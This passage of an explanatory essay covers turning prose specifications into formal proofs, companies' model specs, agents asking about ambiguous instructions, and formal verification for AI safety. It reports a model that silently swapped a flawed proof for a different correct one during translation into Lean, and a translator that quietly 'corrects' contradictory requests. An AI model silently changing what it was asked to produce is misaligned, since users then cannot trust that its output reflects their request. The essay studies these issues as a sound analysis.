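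Running the translation through Lean doesn't help, because Lean's operation for finding the smallest number in a set returns 0 if the set is empty. A translator that uses this operation gets *n* = 0 and *r* = 1, and Lean accepts a proof about a number that the textbook never defined.

The theorem rules out a translator that always answers and is never wrong about such texts, but not one that sometimes replies "I can't tell". A translator also may not need to settle whether *n* exists. It could write "there is a smallest such number, and the identity holds for it", which keeps the textbook's assumption without checking it, just as people can translate a sentence without knowing whether it is true. Bastounis and colleagues require more, because their translator must always either translate or report that translation is impossible.

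The theorem also gives no error rate for ordinary instructions. "Take the coffee to the first person on the list with no meetings today" has the same kind of gap, since everyone may have a meeting, but the robot can check a list of 20 colleagues instantly. The main danger is that if the search returns a default value of 0 when it finds nobody, the robot may deliver the coffee to whoever has number 0.

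Their practical examples are more worrying. They gave GPT-6 Astra a proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative for *x* ≥ −1. The claim is true, but the proof factored the polynomial incorrectly. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it quietly replaced the argument with a correct one. Bastounis and colleagues also compared OpenAI's announced proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, with the Lean version. In one place the written proof states a bound that uses four extra derivatives, while the related Lean results need five and are therefore weaker. They claim only that the Lean code doesn't check the written proof, not that the proof is wrong.

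For a robot's task, it is harmful to change the statement being proved, but harmless to change the proof as long as it proves the right statement. Someone who asks for coffee "before ten but after the eleven o'clock delivery" has made a mistake, and a translator that aims only to produce a formula a solver accepts may silently correct it. Bastounis and colleagues point out that translating the formula back doesn't fully solve this, because that translation may also be unfaithful.

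### Specifications in prose

AI companies also write specifications for models to follow, without translating them into logic. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024 and has revised it several times. It separates rules that nobody can override from defaults that developers or users can change, and illustrates many of them with sample conversations. OpenAI wants its models to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as the letter, and to limit side effects when they act as agents.

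The constitution that Anthropic rewrote for its Claude models in January 2026 contains a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make weapons capable of causing mass casualties. For almost everything else, Anthropic prefers judgement to strict rules, and it explains its reasons so that Claude can apply them to new cases. Where the text is unclear, Claude should choose the reading that makes the whole document most coherent, a step that is unnecessary in a formal specification because each sentence has only one meaning.

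A robot that follows documents like these would probably leave Sam's coffee alone, even though no one mentioned it. It would shout if the kitchen were on fire, and it could bring coffee at 62°C without a curve for "hot". The earlier formulas failed in these cases. But the designer can't prove that the robot will never enter during a call, and may not be able to predict how it will interpret an unfamiliar sentence.

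Models do read the same text differently. *Stress-Testing Model Specs* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) generated over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as a business's profits and fairness to its customers. Twelve models from four companies gave clearly different answers to more than 70,000 of them. Models from different companies have different instructions, so these differences alone don't show that a document is unclear. Better evidence comes from three models that judged the same answers against the same document, OpenAI's Model Spec, and agreed only moderately on whether the answers complied.

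*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) compares this freedom to a judge's discretion. When principles conflict or don't settle a case, whoever compares two answers has to decide which is better, and companies train models on such decisions. Buyl and colleagues found that these models develop their own priorities among the principles, which differ from those of the people who made the decisions. People who change the document may therefore change the model's behaviour less than they expect.

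### Do agents ask when something is missing?

An agent that reads ordinary language can also ask about unclear instructions, but agents often don't. *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) removed details from descriptions of software faults and let agents question a simulated user who had the full description. Asking improved results by up to 74% over working from the incomplete description alone. But the models had trouble telling complete descriptions from incomplete ones, so they often failed to ask when they needed to. The models tested are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at this.

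A formal method has an advantage here because a program like Acar and Goldweber's can compute which cases are unsettled among the readings it has, while a language model working from the words alone has to detect that something is missing. Neither helps if nobody thought of the right reading. For example, the robot can ask Dana whether a knock counts as a disturbance only if it has identified knocks as something people might disagree about.

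### The case for returning to proofs

Some researchers think that good judgement isn't enough for powerful AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving such systems three things:

- a *world model*, which describes how the system's actions affect the world
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

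They argue that a proof covers every situation in the model, while tests can cover only some, so a dangerous system might behave well in tests and badly later. It could be enough to prove, for instance, that the probability of harm is below a certain limit. A cautious world model can allow for several possibilities where the truth is unknown.

Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. Engineers can prove things about a program because they have its complete text. Nobody has a comparable description of a human body or a city, and he doubts anyone will have one soon.

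How much this objection matters depends on what the designer wants to prove. Proving that the office robot never moves faster than half a metre per second requires a model of its motor and wheels, while proving that it disturbs someone on less than 1% of mornings requires a model of everybody in the office. Most of the harms that worry supporters of guaranteed safety involve people, so they seem closer to the second case.

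Proofs have become much cheaper since 2024. GPT-5.6 Sol proved a planner's estimates correct at about $17 per domain, and Bastounis and colleagues mention that Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines. The lower cost removes one practical objection to guaranteed safety, but it doesn't make the world model or the specification more accurate.

The approach works best where a program can test the formal model against the system it describes. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents read the code of 48 software systems, such as databases, and write a formal model of each and rules the system should obey. Specula records what the software does and checks that the model allows it. If the model doesn't, the agents repair it. Another program then searches the model for ways to break the rules, and Specula tries to reproduce each violation in the real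 software.

This process found 249 bugs. Cheng and colleagues had reported 89 of them to developers, who had so far confirmed 68. The agents also had to work out the rules, since these are seldom written in the code. Under a standard rule for one kind of database, a change counts as final only once most of the computers have saved it to disk. MongoDB can be set up to skip this step to save time, and Specula found from the code's history that MongoDB's developers had intended this. If Specula had used the standard rule, it would have reported their decision as a bug.

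Unlike Specula, which can replay a suspected failure any number of times, the office robot can't replay a morning to find out whether Dana would have minded the knock.
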